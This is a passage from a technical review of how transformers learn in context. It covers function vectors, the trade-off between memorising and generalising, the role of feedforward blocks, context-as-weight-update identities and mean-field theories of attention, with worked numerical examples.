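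To find the cause of the limit, the researchers built a reduced model of the task recognition head. It receives the pairs directly, encodes and averages them, and decodes the result, so the size of the function vector and the depth of each feedforward block can vary separately. A second hidden layer in the encoder made almost no difference, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the threshold about tenfold. The threshold also rose roughly exponentially with the function vector's dimension when this was below 100. Recognising a chain thus seems to be easier than storing its transition table and retrieving it. The numbers do not carry over directly to the full transformer, because the reduced model needed two hidden layers in the decoder to reach thresholds in the thousands, and the transformer's feedforward blocks have only one.

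### Generalising with a function vector

A task recognition head can also generalise. With ten states there are 100 possible pairs, so a function vector with about 100 dimensions can hold the frequency of every pair. To do this, the encoder gives each pair its own direction, and the average then contains the whole table of pair frequencies. The decoder selects the row for the current state and divides each entry by the sum of the row:

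$$\hat P(b\mid a)=\frac{\varphi_{ab}}{\sum_c\varphi_{ac}} .$$

This is the same estimate that an induction head produces, but without any matching.

The reduced model learned to generalise in this way when its vector was large enough and it trained on enough different chains. With few chains it memorised, even if the vector had room for all the pair frequencies. The same happened in the full transformer when the researchers forced its second attention layer to average uniformly, which rules out an induction head. All four phases still appeared once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions. The main model had only 64 dimensions, so its function vector was too small for the full table of pair frequencies.

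### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch without reference to circuits. They trained transformers on $K$ tasks of one type, which were urns with different mixtures of balls, linear regressions, or pairs of items and labels. They then described each network's prediction as a mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After $t$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

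$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\ln2\,\big(c_M^{\beta}-c_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and $c_G$ and $c_M$ are their complexities, estimated as the compressed size of the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor has the lower loss but is more complex, because it has to list all $K$ tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. As evidence accumulates, the loss term can outweigh it, and the network starts to memorise.

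With only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted for each setting, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining 97% of the variance on average in regression. It also implies that the time until a network memorises grows more than proportionally with the extra complexity. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term at the same difference in loss would make the wait four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed in the urn task that the wait grows faster than the number of tasks.

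This account describes the average course of training better than the race. It gives one outcome for each $K$ and $t$, so it doesn't explain why networks with 94 chains split into two groups. Slowing the induction circuit changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the ideal strategies, so the formula could match the resulting shift only if its constants were refitted. Wurgaft and colleagues also considered only two predictors, whereas four occur with Markov chains.

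The formula also suggests that a network should eventually memorise as long as memorising gives a lower loss, and that it should generalise permanently only when the two predictors are practically the same. Gibson and colleagues instead propose that permanent generalisation occurs because the network runs out of capacity. The two explanations overlap in practice, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feedforward blocks reduced the penalty on complexity and led to more memorising. Deciding between them would require very long training runs near the supposed capacity limit.

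### Task diversity in linear attention

In linear regression, a threshold can arise without any race. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a single layer trained on prompts whose regression weights come from a fixed list of $k$ vectors in $d$ dimensions. They measured how much larger the error is on new regression weights than on those in the list. For noiseless labels, long contexts and ample training data, this gap is

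$$1-\frac kd\quad\text{for }k<d,\qquad 0\quad\text{for }k>d,$$

where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. With shorter contexts and less training data, the transition is smoother, and for large $k$ the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/k$.

The gap has a geometric interpretation. With 5 training vectors in 10 dimensions, on average half of a random new vector lies outside the space they span, and training does not teach the layer those directions. Ten or more random training vectors span the whole space. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* extends this idea to tasks drawn from several subspaces. It shows that a fully trained model can handle any task in the combined span of the subspaces, even in regions without training tasks, but no task outside that span.

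The layer therefore "memorises" in a weaker sense than a task recognition head does, because it learns which directions occur rather than looking up individual tasks. Lu and colleagues also examined the ideal memorising predictor, which averages over the $k$ stored vectors as in the formula for Markov chains. The number of training tasks it needs to do well on new tasks grows exponentially with $d$.

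The linear rule's apparent fit to Markov chains is probably a coincidence. A transition table for ten states has 90 free entries, since each of its ten rows must sum to one, and the first threshold lies near 94. But the interventions of Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold to roughly 190 and 940 without changing the number of free entries.

The theory of Lu and colleagues describes the layer at the end of training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, follow a similar linear layer throughout training on a finite set of prompts. For inputs with $D$ dimensions, the layer has $D(D+1)$ relevant weights. These combine into independent directions, and the component along each direction approaches its final value exponentially at its own rate. The error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls when there are many.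 Each prompt in this model has its own regression weights, so adding tasks also adds training data.

### Known and new tasks in separate subspaces

A network need not choose one strategy for all inputs. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both in the same small transformers, which they trained on rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains with six states. They define the function vector $v_k$ of a task as the average hidden state after a long context from that task, minus the average over all tasks. For a shorter context, the hidden state in the middle layers is approximately

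$$h\approx\mu+\sum_{k}\beta_k\,v_k+u_s,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_s$ depends on the current token, and the coefficients $\beta_k$ are positive and sum to one. In networks trained on three tasks, these coefficients closely followed the posterior probabilities of the tasks. If the prompt so far makes the tasks 70%, 20% and 10% likely, the state contains about $0.7v_1+0.2v_2+0.1v_3$. This is a concrete way to encode a posterior, which is what the decoders of Gibson and colleagues found in their function vectors. When Yan and colleagues replaced the coefficients with random ones, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, so the later layers do use them.

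The sum has separate terms for the task and the current token, but in a Markov chain the next state depends on their combination. In the last layer of the Markov chain model, the interaction between task and token accounted for about half of the variance they explained, compared with 2% or less in the first three layers. This is consistent with a decoder that combines the two late in the network.

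Mixtures of a few function vectors cannot represent every new task. Three function vectors that sum to zero span only a plane, whereas a six-sided die has five independent probabilities. To study new tasks, Yan and colleagues trained networks on three frequent tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare tasks. With many rare tasks, the hidden states for new tasks moved into a subspace almost at right angles to the plane. The researchers then suppressed the part of the hidden state that lay in one subspace or the other. The table shows how much of the benefit of the context this destroyed for Markov chains:

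| Suppressed subspace | Frequent tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plane of the function vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Subspace for new tasks | 2% | 99.6% |

A value above 100% means the network did worse than it did without the context. The researchers had selected the second subspace for its effect on rare tasks, so its large effect on new tasks is not surprising. The more informative result is that suppressing it hardly affected frequent tasks.

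These networks also switched from recognising tasks to computing from the context as the number of rare tasks grew. The rare tasks shared a fixed 10% of the data, so adding more of them left fewer examples of each. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per rare task constant, the switch disappeared in the range they could test. Making the network wider only delayed the switch. This fits the race account, in which fewer examples of each task slow down memorising, but it does not rule out a capacity limit at much larger numbers of tasks.

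The geometric description requires a compact summary of the context. It held for Markov chains whose next state depends on up to ten earlier states, but failed for sequences with hidden strings of nested brackets. In those sequences, the hidden state encoded the entire string of brackets so far, and no stable function vector existed.

Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. With more examples of a familiar task, such as antonyms or translation into French, the hidden states in the middle layers moved towards that task's function vector. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, the hidden states for unnatural variants of the tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the space of the function vectors. They also tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on statements by one of three personas, and the coefficient of the right persona rose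 from one third to 0.95 over 128 statements. They did not intervene in these models. The low overlap alone is weak evidence that language models have a separate mechanism for new tasks, because almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to a plane.

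## What feedforward blocks contribute

A stack of linear attention layers can fit only linear functions of the query, however deep it is. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves this limit and shows that feedforward blocks remove it by computing nonlinear features of the inputs. Other researchers describe the context as having the same effect, within a single prediction, as a temporary change to the feedforward blocks' weights.

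### Why more attention layers do not help

In the model of Sun and colleagues, the examples receive no information from the query. Let $z_i$ be the vector at example $i$ and $z_q$ the vector at the query. With $N$ examples, one layer of linear attention changes the query's vector to

$$z_q+P\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_iz_i^{\top}\right)Q\,z_q ,$$

where $P$ contains the value weights and $Q$ the merged key and query weights. The bracket is a pooled statistic of the examples, so the layer multiplies $z_q$ by a matrix that depends only on the context. After any number of layers, the result is still a matrix times the original $z_q$, and the prediction has the form

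$$\hat y=\alpha+\beta\cdot x_q .$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ can depend on the examples in complicated ways, since the output of $L$ layers is a polynomial of degree $3^L$ in the entries of the prompt. But for a given set of examples, the prediction is always a straight line or a plane in $x_q$. If the rule is $y=x^2$ and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the best straight line is the constant 1. Its mean squared error is 2, the full variance of the labels.

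Softmax attention can fit a curve because its weights depend nonlinearly on the query, but it needs examples close to the query.

### Polynomial features, then a gradient step

Sun and colleagues put a feedforward block before each attention layer. The block multiplies two linear functions of the vector $h$ entry by entry and adds the result to the stream:

$$h\;\to\;h+(W_0h)\odot(W_1h).$$

Many current language models use gated linear units as feedforward blocks. A simplified version multiplies two linear functions of each token entry by entry. If every token also stores a constant 1, an entry of the product can be $x\cdot x=x^2$ or $(x+1)(x-1)=x^2-1$. With several input variables, it can also be $x_1x_2$. Any quadratic rule is linear in such features, so the next attention layer can fit it with the same gradient step used for linear regression.

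For example, take the rule $y=x^2$ and five examples with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose labels are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The average of $y_ix_i$ is zero, because positive and negative inputs cancel, and the best linear predictor gives the average label, 2, for every query. Now let the feedforward block compute the features 1, $x$ and $x^2-2$, the last of them as $(x+\sqrt2)(x-\sqrt2)$. The attention layer can then work with these averages:

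| Feature | $1$ | $x$ | $x^2-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of label times feature | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Average of squared feature | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Weight after one step from zero | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A preconditioner divides the first row of numbers by the second to give the weights in the last row. The prediction is $2+(x^2-2)=x^2$, so the model correctly predicts 9 for the query $x=3$, even though no label in the prompt is above 4.

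One step is enough here because the three features are uncorrelated over these five inputs and the preconditioner fits them exactly. With random inputs, a trained preconditioner can match the features only on average, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. It can still be large. For one input variable, with standard Gaussian inputs and coefficients, the mean squared error in long contexts is about $64/N$, while the mean squared label is 5. Reducing the error to 1% of that takes about 1,300 examples. (The preprint's formula gives $3.5/N$ for this case, which is too low.)

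A general quadratic rule in $d$ variables requires $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ features, which is 15 for four variables and 5,151 for 100. If a block cannot hold the feature $x_1x_2$, that term's contribution to the labels remains in the error, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. A deeper model can avoid this by spreading the features over several blocks. The first block computes products with $x_1$, the second computes products with $x_2$, and so on, which takes only $2d+1$ features at a time, or 201 for 100 variables. Each attention layer then updates only the weights of the features currently present, a method called block-coordinate descent.

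Sun and colleagues trained such models on prompts of 200 examples, with 12 dimensions for the features. A quadratic rule in four variables has 15 features, too many for those dimensions, but the deeper models still learned the task, and their error fell as the number of blocks grew. A six-layer model without feedforward blocks did far worse. With three variables, all ten features fit into one block, and more blocks still helped, presumably because each one allows another gradient step.

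Another experiment tested whether later blocks build on the features from earlier ones. Two product-based blocks in a row can produce terms up to degree four, because the second can multiply products that the first computed. On cubic rules in four variables, the researchers compared an ordinary ten-layer model with one whose feedforward blocks could use only the original inputs. The restricted model can form $x_1x_2$ but not $x_1x_2x_3$, and its error was much higher, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism in models with linear attention and product-based blocks, but it doesn't establish whether language models build features for in-context learning this way.

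### A nonlinear block after attention

In a standard transformer layer, the feedforward block comes after attention and receives the pooled result instead of the individual examples. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models*, analysed this arrangement for labels of the form

$$y=\sigma_*(\theta\cdot x)+\text{noise},$$

where $\sigma_*$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Their two examples are ReLU, which is $\max(0,u)$, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Linear attention supplies a vector $h$ that contains the product of every entry of $x_q$ with every entry of the pooled statistic $\frac1N\sum_iy_ix_i$, and with the average squared label. The feedforward block then predicts

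$$\hat y=w\cdot\sigma(Fh).$$

The matrix $F$ is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only $w$.

Demir and Doğan proved that replacing $\sigma$ with a finite-degree polynomial plus random noise leaves the prediction error unchanged in the limit where the numbers of dimensions, examples, training prompts, training tasks and hidden units all grow together. In this limit, the entries of $Fh$ are Gaussian, so $\sigma$ can be expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. The terms above a certain degree then affect the error only as random noise would. In simulations with 80 input dimensions, the transformer and the polynomial model had almost the same error.

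Whether the block helps depends on its activation function $\sigma$. For ReLU labels, a block with ReLU units had a lower error than linear attention alone, while a block with tanh units brought little or no improvement. Symmetry may explain this difference. Reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of $h$, and since $\tanh(-u)=-\tanh(u)$, it also reverses the sign of a tanh block's prediction. But $\max(0,u)=u/2+|u|/2$, and the $|u|/2$ term doesn't change sign with $u$, so a tanh block cannot represent it. For tanh labels, there is less to gain from any nonlinear block because a linear function already explains 93% of their variance, compared with 73% for ReLU labels.

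The block also needs a long enough context. For ReLU labels, it began to clearly outperform linear attention at about one example per input dimension. In shorter contexts, the pooled statistic is a poor estimate of $\theta$. Even with linear, noiseless labels, its noise is as large as its signal at one example per dimension, and taking powers of the estimate compounds the noise. The error also peaked when there were about as many hidden units as training prompts, though a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) reduced this peak.

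A random first layer is a severe restriction. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, partly removed it by training $F$ with one large gradient step. The polynomial equivalence still held under strong assumptions about the attention output. With both ReLU and tanh units, the block now outperformed linear attention in a test where half of the tasks had a $\theta$ that strongly favoured one direction. When all directions of $\theta$ were equally likely, a larger gradient step on $F$ brought no improvement, even if the inputs had a preferred direction.

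A feedforward block after attention cannot replace features computed before attention. Suppose the labels are $y=(\theta\cdot x)^2$. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ then have the same label, so the average of $y_ix_i$ tends to zero, and a later block cannot recover the direction of $\theta$ from it. Averages of $y$ times products such as $x_1x_2$ retain the direction, but these products must be computed by a nonlinear step before the averaging. The task recognition head has feedforward blocks both before and after attention for a similar reason, one to encode the context and one to decode the function vector. In a deep transformer, each layer's feedforward block comes after one attention block and before the next, so it can serve both purposes.

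### Context as a temporary weight change

For the feedforward block at the last token, the context is simply a shift in its input. Let $a$ be the output of attention at that token without the context, and $a+\delta$ the output with it. The first weight matrix $W$ of the block then computes $W(a+\delta)$ instead of $Wa$. Dherin and colleagues point out that a changed matrix would give the same result from the old input:

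$$W(a+\delta)=(W+\Delta W)\,a,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

To verify this, multiply $\Delta W$ by $a$. Since $a^{\top}a=\|a\|^2$, the result is $W\delta$, which is exactly what the context adds. The matrix $\Delta W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. With small numbers,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.8\\0.6&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

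Both $W(a+\delta)$ and $(W+\Delta W)a$ equal $(3,6)$.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feedforward block through the residual stream, so a second change has to supply the missing $\delta$. Dherin and colleagues add it to the block's output bias. They then patch the network layer by layer, starting with the first. Once the first layer has the right output, the second layer receives the right input, so the same formula applies to it.

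In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the examples differed by only about $10^{-6}$ from the patched model's outputs without them. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the formula from the last token to every position and adapted it to the usual placement of layer normalisation. In the paper's five-layer model, the mean squared difference was at most about $10^{-13}$ in every block.

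Many current language models have no output bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that its place can be taken by a rank-one change to the output matrix or by a change to the vector that Gemma models use to rescale the block's output. They asked Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then had the model generate the forecast without the prompt, using newly computed weights for every token. All the tokens matched with 32-bit numbers, but only 87.5% matched with 16-bit numbers because the method divides by values close to zero. A more stable version raised this to 100%. The method also worked for a prompt with an image and for Falcon, another family of language models.

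These experiments confirm the algebra and test its numerical stability, but they don't test a prediction about how the model works. Goldwaser and colleagues compute the patches from activations they record while running the model with the full prompt, and the patched model must reproduce those same activations.

### Whether the identity describes learning

Like Ren and Liu's equivalence for softmax attention, the identity holds even for random weights, and for any shift $\delta$, including one that makes the prediction worse. The weight change also depends on the query. In the numerical example, the weight change computed for the first query has no effect on a second query with attention output $(2,-1)$, because $\Delta W\,(2,-1)^{\top}=0$. If the weight change has to be recomputed for every token from a run that includes the context, it contains no information beyond what is in the attention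 output. One could therefore object that the identity restates the computation without showing that any learning takes place.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of a growing context as gradient descent. Adding the context tokens one at a time gives a series of matrices $W_0,W_1,W_2,\dots$, and each step lowers a loss that, with the learning rate absorbed into it, is

$$L_i(W)=-\operatorname{tr}\big((W_{i+1}-W_i)^{\top}W\big).$$

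The gradient of this loss is $-(W_{i+1}-W_i)$, so one step of gradient descent goes from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$. But any sequence of matrices is gradient descent in this sense, because the loss is defined using the step it is supposed to explain.

The current version of their paper gives several answers to such doubts, one of which concerns the choice of $\Delta W$. Infinitely many matrices satisfy the identity, since adding any matrix $M$ with $Ma=0$ makes no difference. The one in the formula has the smallest sum of squared entries and no effect on inputs orthogonal to $a$. These properties make the choice less arbitrary, but they are properties of the formula, not of the model.

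A more informative experiment compared processing regression examples in context with fine-tuning the feedforward weights on the same examples by stochastic gradient descent. The error on new queries fell similarly in both cases, and the implicit weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the training gradients. The identity does not guarantee this alignment, since an arbitrary shift $\delta$ would not generally line up with a gradient. However, the model was trained for in-context regression, where earlier work had already found computations that resemble gradient steps, so further tests are needed before extending the result to language models.

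They also replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the context one token at a time into a running state. The identity holds for both, but the weight changes became steadily smaller with attention and stayed erratic with the recurrent network, which Dherin and colleagues take as an explanation for its weaker in-context learning. The difference is real, but the weight changes are not needed to see it. By the formula,

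$$\|W_{i+1}-W_i\|=\frac{\|W(\delta_{i+1}-\delta_i)\|}{\|a\|},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the shift after $i$ context tokens, so the same information is available directly from the layer's output.

Goldwaser and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original paper, accept the main limitation, which is that being able to compress a context into weights does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm when it processes a prompt. The identity is therefore best seen as an exact redescription of the computation, and evidence for learning has to come from how $\delta$ depends on the examples.

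### One weight change for many queries

A single weight change that worked for every query would be more substantial, because it would have to store the task itself. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for such a change in Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. For a set of tokens $k$ with attention outputs $a_k$ and shifts $\delta_k$, they choose the matrix $M$ that minimises $\sum_k\|Ma_k-W\delta_k\|^2$. The solution is

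$$M=\Big(\sum_kW\delta_k\,a_k^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_ka_ka_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the numerical example, suppose the context causes the same shift $\delta=(2,1)$ for both queries, $(1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$. The formula gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.4\\1.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which adds the required $W\delta=(2,3)$ in both cases. But for a third query with the attention output $(3,1)$, it adds $(4,6)$, twice as much as it should. A matrix acts in proportion to its input and cannot produce a constant shift. For this reason, among others, the method also adds the average of the $\delta_k$ as a separate vector. This is similar to steering a model with the average difference between its activations on two sets of prompts, and Mazzawi and colleagues offer it as a justification for that practice.

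They fitted the changes layer by layer to runs with an instruction, and then tested the model without it:

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97% | 93% |
| Spanish to English | 98% | 95% |
| Country's capital | 79% | 48% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

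Ten examples were enough to fit the patch for the two arithmetic tasks. In the last task, the patch had to store information that was not already in the model's weights. It stored up to four pairs perfectly and larger sets slightly less well. Accuracy fell considerably when the question was worded differently from the prompts used to compute the patch, so the method partly fits the form of the prompt.

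Feedforward weights can hold many instructions in a reusable form. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary in-context learning, because the fitting procedure combines activations from many separate runs, while a model answering a single prompt has only that prompt. The large loss on capital cities shows that a fixed change is sometimes a poor substitute for a shift that attention computes for each query.

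### Testing the roles in language models

Ablating feedforward blocks in a language model can help show which of these roles matter in practice, but the results are easy to misread because feedforward weights also help store facts. ROME, a model-editing method that Dherin and colleagues discuss, changes a fact through a rank-one update to a feedforward matrix. A model with an ablated block might therefore fail to complete "France:" with "Paris" because it can no longer retrieve the name, even if it has correctly inferred the task from the examples. A control prompt that asks for the capital in words, without examples, would help distinguish a failure to retrieve the fact from a failure to infer the task.

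The position of the ablation also matters. Replacing a block's output with its average only at the examples would interfere with features that the model computes before pooling, while doing so only at the last token would interfere with how the model uses the pooled result. The function vectors in GPT-J work only if enough layers follow the point of insertion, which is a reason to expect an effect at the last token. However, that experiment does not separate the effect of the feedforward blocks in those layers from that of the attention heads.

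## Mean-field descriptions of attention

Mean-field theories describe a computation using averages. The method comes from physics. A magnet contains too many atoms to calculate the forces between every pair, so physicists model each atom as responding to the average effect of all the others. Attention poses a similar problem, since a context of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs in every head. But researchers use the term "mean field" for averages over the tokens in a context, the weights of a model, or a large body of text, and they use the resulting theories to answer different questions about in-context learning.

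### The context as a probability distribution

Without position information, softmax attention depends on the context only through the relative frequencies of the token vectors. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, therefore represent the context by a probability distribution $\mu$ over token vectors. With one head, an attention layer maps a vector $x$ to

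$$\Gamma(\mu,x)=x+W_O\,\frac{\int e^{(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Kz)/\sqrt{d_k}}\;W_Vz\;d\mu(z)}{\int e^{(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Kz)/\sqrt{d_k}}\;d\mu(z)} .$$

For a context of $N$ tokens, $\mu$ gives each token probability $1/N$, and the integrals become the sums of ordinary attention. The formula also works for a smooth distribution, which corresponds to an infinitely long context. The layer moves every context token by the same formula, and the next layer receives the distribution of the moved tokens.

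The mean-field description suits the standard model of in-context learning, in which the examples are independent draws from a distribution that $\theta$ determines. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) accordingly treats in-context learning as a map from context distributions to functions that answer queries. Linear attention without a denominator depends on the context only through an average of values times keys, the pooled statistic described earlier. Raj and Reddy's theory, in which layers share such statistics, builds on the same view of the context.

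The distribution $\mu$ leaves out the number of examples. Writing every example twice does not change $\mu$, but it should change the prediction if the copies are independent observations. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query 3, ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ predicts 5. If each example occurs twice, the slope rises to $20/11$ and the prediction to 5.45. A model therefore needs another indication of the context's length to weigh the evidence correctly. A special first token could provide it, since its share of an average shrinks as the context grows.

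Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers can approximate any continuous map from $\mu$ and $x$ to an output, to any chosen accuracy, if the tokens come from a bounded region. A single transformer achieves that accuracy for contexts of every length, including infinite ones. For tokens of dimension $d$ and outputs of dimension $d'$, it needs at most $d'$ heads per layer and an embedding dimension of at most $d+3d'$, however high the accuracy. But the theorem does not limit the size of the feedforward blocks, and the proof leaves out layer normalisation. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds the weights it proves exist.

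Continuity excludes some important behaviour. Changing one token in a million changes $\mu$ very little, so a continuous map must give nearly the same output. But if an induction head copies from a single earlier match, changing the token after that match changes the output completely. A transformer can do this for contexts up to some maximum length, but not with the same weights for every length. Suppose the matching token has a score 10 higher than all the others. It then receives 96% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a context of a million. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that the softmax must become sharper as the context grows, or a head can no longer pick out the relevant tokens.

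The difficulty disappears if the matches make up a fixed share of the context. In a ten-state Markov chain, regardless of the context's length, about a tenth of the positions match the current state, so the matching step of a statistical induction head has an infinite-context limit.

The earlier step, copying the previous token, fits the mean-field description less well. For models that read from left to right, Furuya and colleagues assign each token a time between 0 and 1, and attention includes only tokens with earlier times. As the context grows, the gap between neighbouring tokens shrinks to zero, so "the previous token" has no meaning in the limit. The theorem for this case also assumes that the distribution of tokens changes smoothly over time. The theory describes an induction circuit best if each token already contains its predecessor.

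Other work studies how a transformer can change a whole distribution of tokens, rather than which answers it can give to a query. Furuya, de Hoop and Lassas (2025) characterised these changes in *Transformers through the lens of support-preserving maps between measures*. One condition is that identical tokens must remain identical. *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (2026) contains a corresponding approximation theorem.

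### How quickly a finite context approaches the limit

With an unlimited context, the examples determine $\theta$ exactly, as long as different values of $\theta$ produce different distributions. This removes the statistical uncertainty and leaves only the computation, so the infinite-context limit is useful for studying what attention computes. Applying the limit to a real context requires showing how closely that context approaches it.

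The limit is simplest for Gaussian tokens. If $\mu$ has mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, multiplying its density by $e^{u\cdot z}$ and rescaling gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $m+\Sigma u$. With $u=W_K^{\top}W_Qx/\sqrt{d_k}$, the softmax average is

$$W_V\big(m+\Sigma\,W_K^{\top}W_Q\,x/\sqrt{d_k}\big),$$

which is linear in the query apart from a constant. Xu and Fang's stack of softmax layers, which take gradient steps in regression, relies on the same limit. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, proved that a softmax layer with a long prompt stays close to its infinite-prompt counterpart throughout training. Theorems about how linear attention learns regression therefore carry over to softmax attention, provided the prompts are long enough and the inputs are Gaussian.

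Sharper attention requires longer prompts to get close to the mean-field limit. For example, suppose that tokens are drawn from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and that a token $z$ gets attention weight proportional to $e^{uz}$, so that the weighted average tends to $u$ as the prompt grows. For $u=1$, 100 tokens are enough to get within about 0.2 of the limit. For $u=3$, 100 tokens are usually too few, because only one token in 740 is larger than 3. The largest of 100 is typically only about 2.5, and the average cannot exceed it. For $u=5$, the head depends on tokens larger than 5, which occur about once in 3.5 million.

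Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, measure sharpness by a number $H$, which they call the attention horizon. It is roughly the largest query-key score of two tokens that each lie one standard deviation from the mean. For Gaussian tokens, they predict that the error in the average output of a layer falls as

$$N^{-r},\qquad r=\frac{1}{2(1+H^2)} .$$

| Attention horizon $H$ | Exponent $r$ | Tokens needed to halve the error |
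|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,024 times as many |

Simulations in four dimensions agreed well with this formula. In the extreme case where all the attention goes to the highest score, the error for one-dimensional Gaussian tokens falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln N}$, so halving the error seen at 100 tokens requires 100 million tokens. Bohbot and colleagues could prove only a much smaller exponent, about 0.015 at $H=1$, for a broader class of distributions whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

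Convergence was also slower than the usual $1/\sqrt N$ on real text. Bohbot and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird, a 12-layer text model, to sort scientific papers into 11 categories, then let each query attend to a random sample of the tokens. With a quarter of the tokens, about 1,100, the model was 84.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for full attention. Doubling the sample added only 0.7 percentage points. Sampling has little effect on classifying a long document because many tokens carry the same information, but a prompt with eight examples, all of them needed, lacks this redundancy.

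In a deep network, the tokens are no longer independent after the first layer because they have all attended to the same context, so errors could build up. *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for transformers the error at the query is still at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N$ at every depth. For more general maps of the context, the paper's bound in $d$ dimensions is $N^{-1/d}$, so halving the error in ten dimensions can take 1,024 times as many tokens. Transformers do better because each layer uses the context only through averages. Their faster rate is consistent with the slow rates above because sharp attention can make the constant enormous. The paper also bounds the difference between training on finite and infinite contexts, but this bound holds for any number of training steps only if the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

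Cole, Nelsen and Furuya (2026), in *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data*, obtained rates that get worse as the dimension increases, even for transformers. These rates are for the distance between the whole output distribution and its limit, which is harder to approximate than the output at one query. For in-context learning, the error at the query usually matters more.

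### Tokens that cluster with depth

The same description allows researchers to follow the context through many layers. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, treats tokens as particles on a sphere and depth as continuous time. In the simplest model, the queries, keys and values are all the token vectors themselves, and

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\Pi_i\,\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}} .$$

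The projection $\Pi_i$ removes the component along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere. The parameter $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the attention. Every token moves towards a weighted average of the others. In three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement.

Complete collapse would end in-context learning, because attention over identical tokens returns the same vector for every query. But the tokens can first spend a long time in several separate clusters. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, found three phases when the sharpness grows with the number of tokens. The tokens quickly collapse to a low-dimensional subspace, then form clusters, which finally merge one after another.

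Trained models show signs of clustering. In ALBERT, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer, the inner products between token vectors move towards 1 over 48 layers. However, the theorem about complete collapse concerns a model without feedforward blocks, causal masking or trained weight matrices. That model describes what repeated averaging does if nothing opposes it, but does not explain how a trained network combines examples. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) examines how training can counteract clustering.

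### Averages over the model's weights

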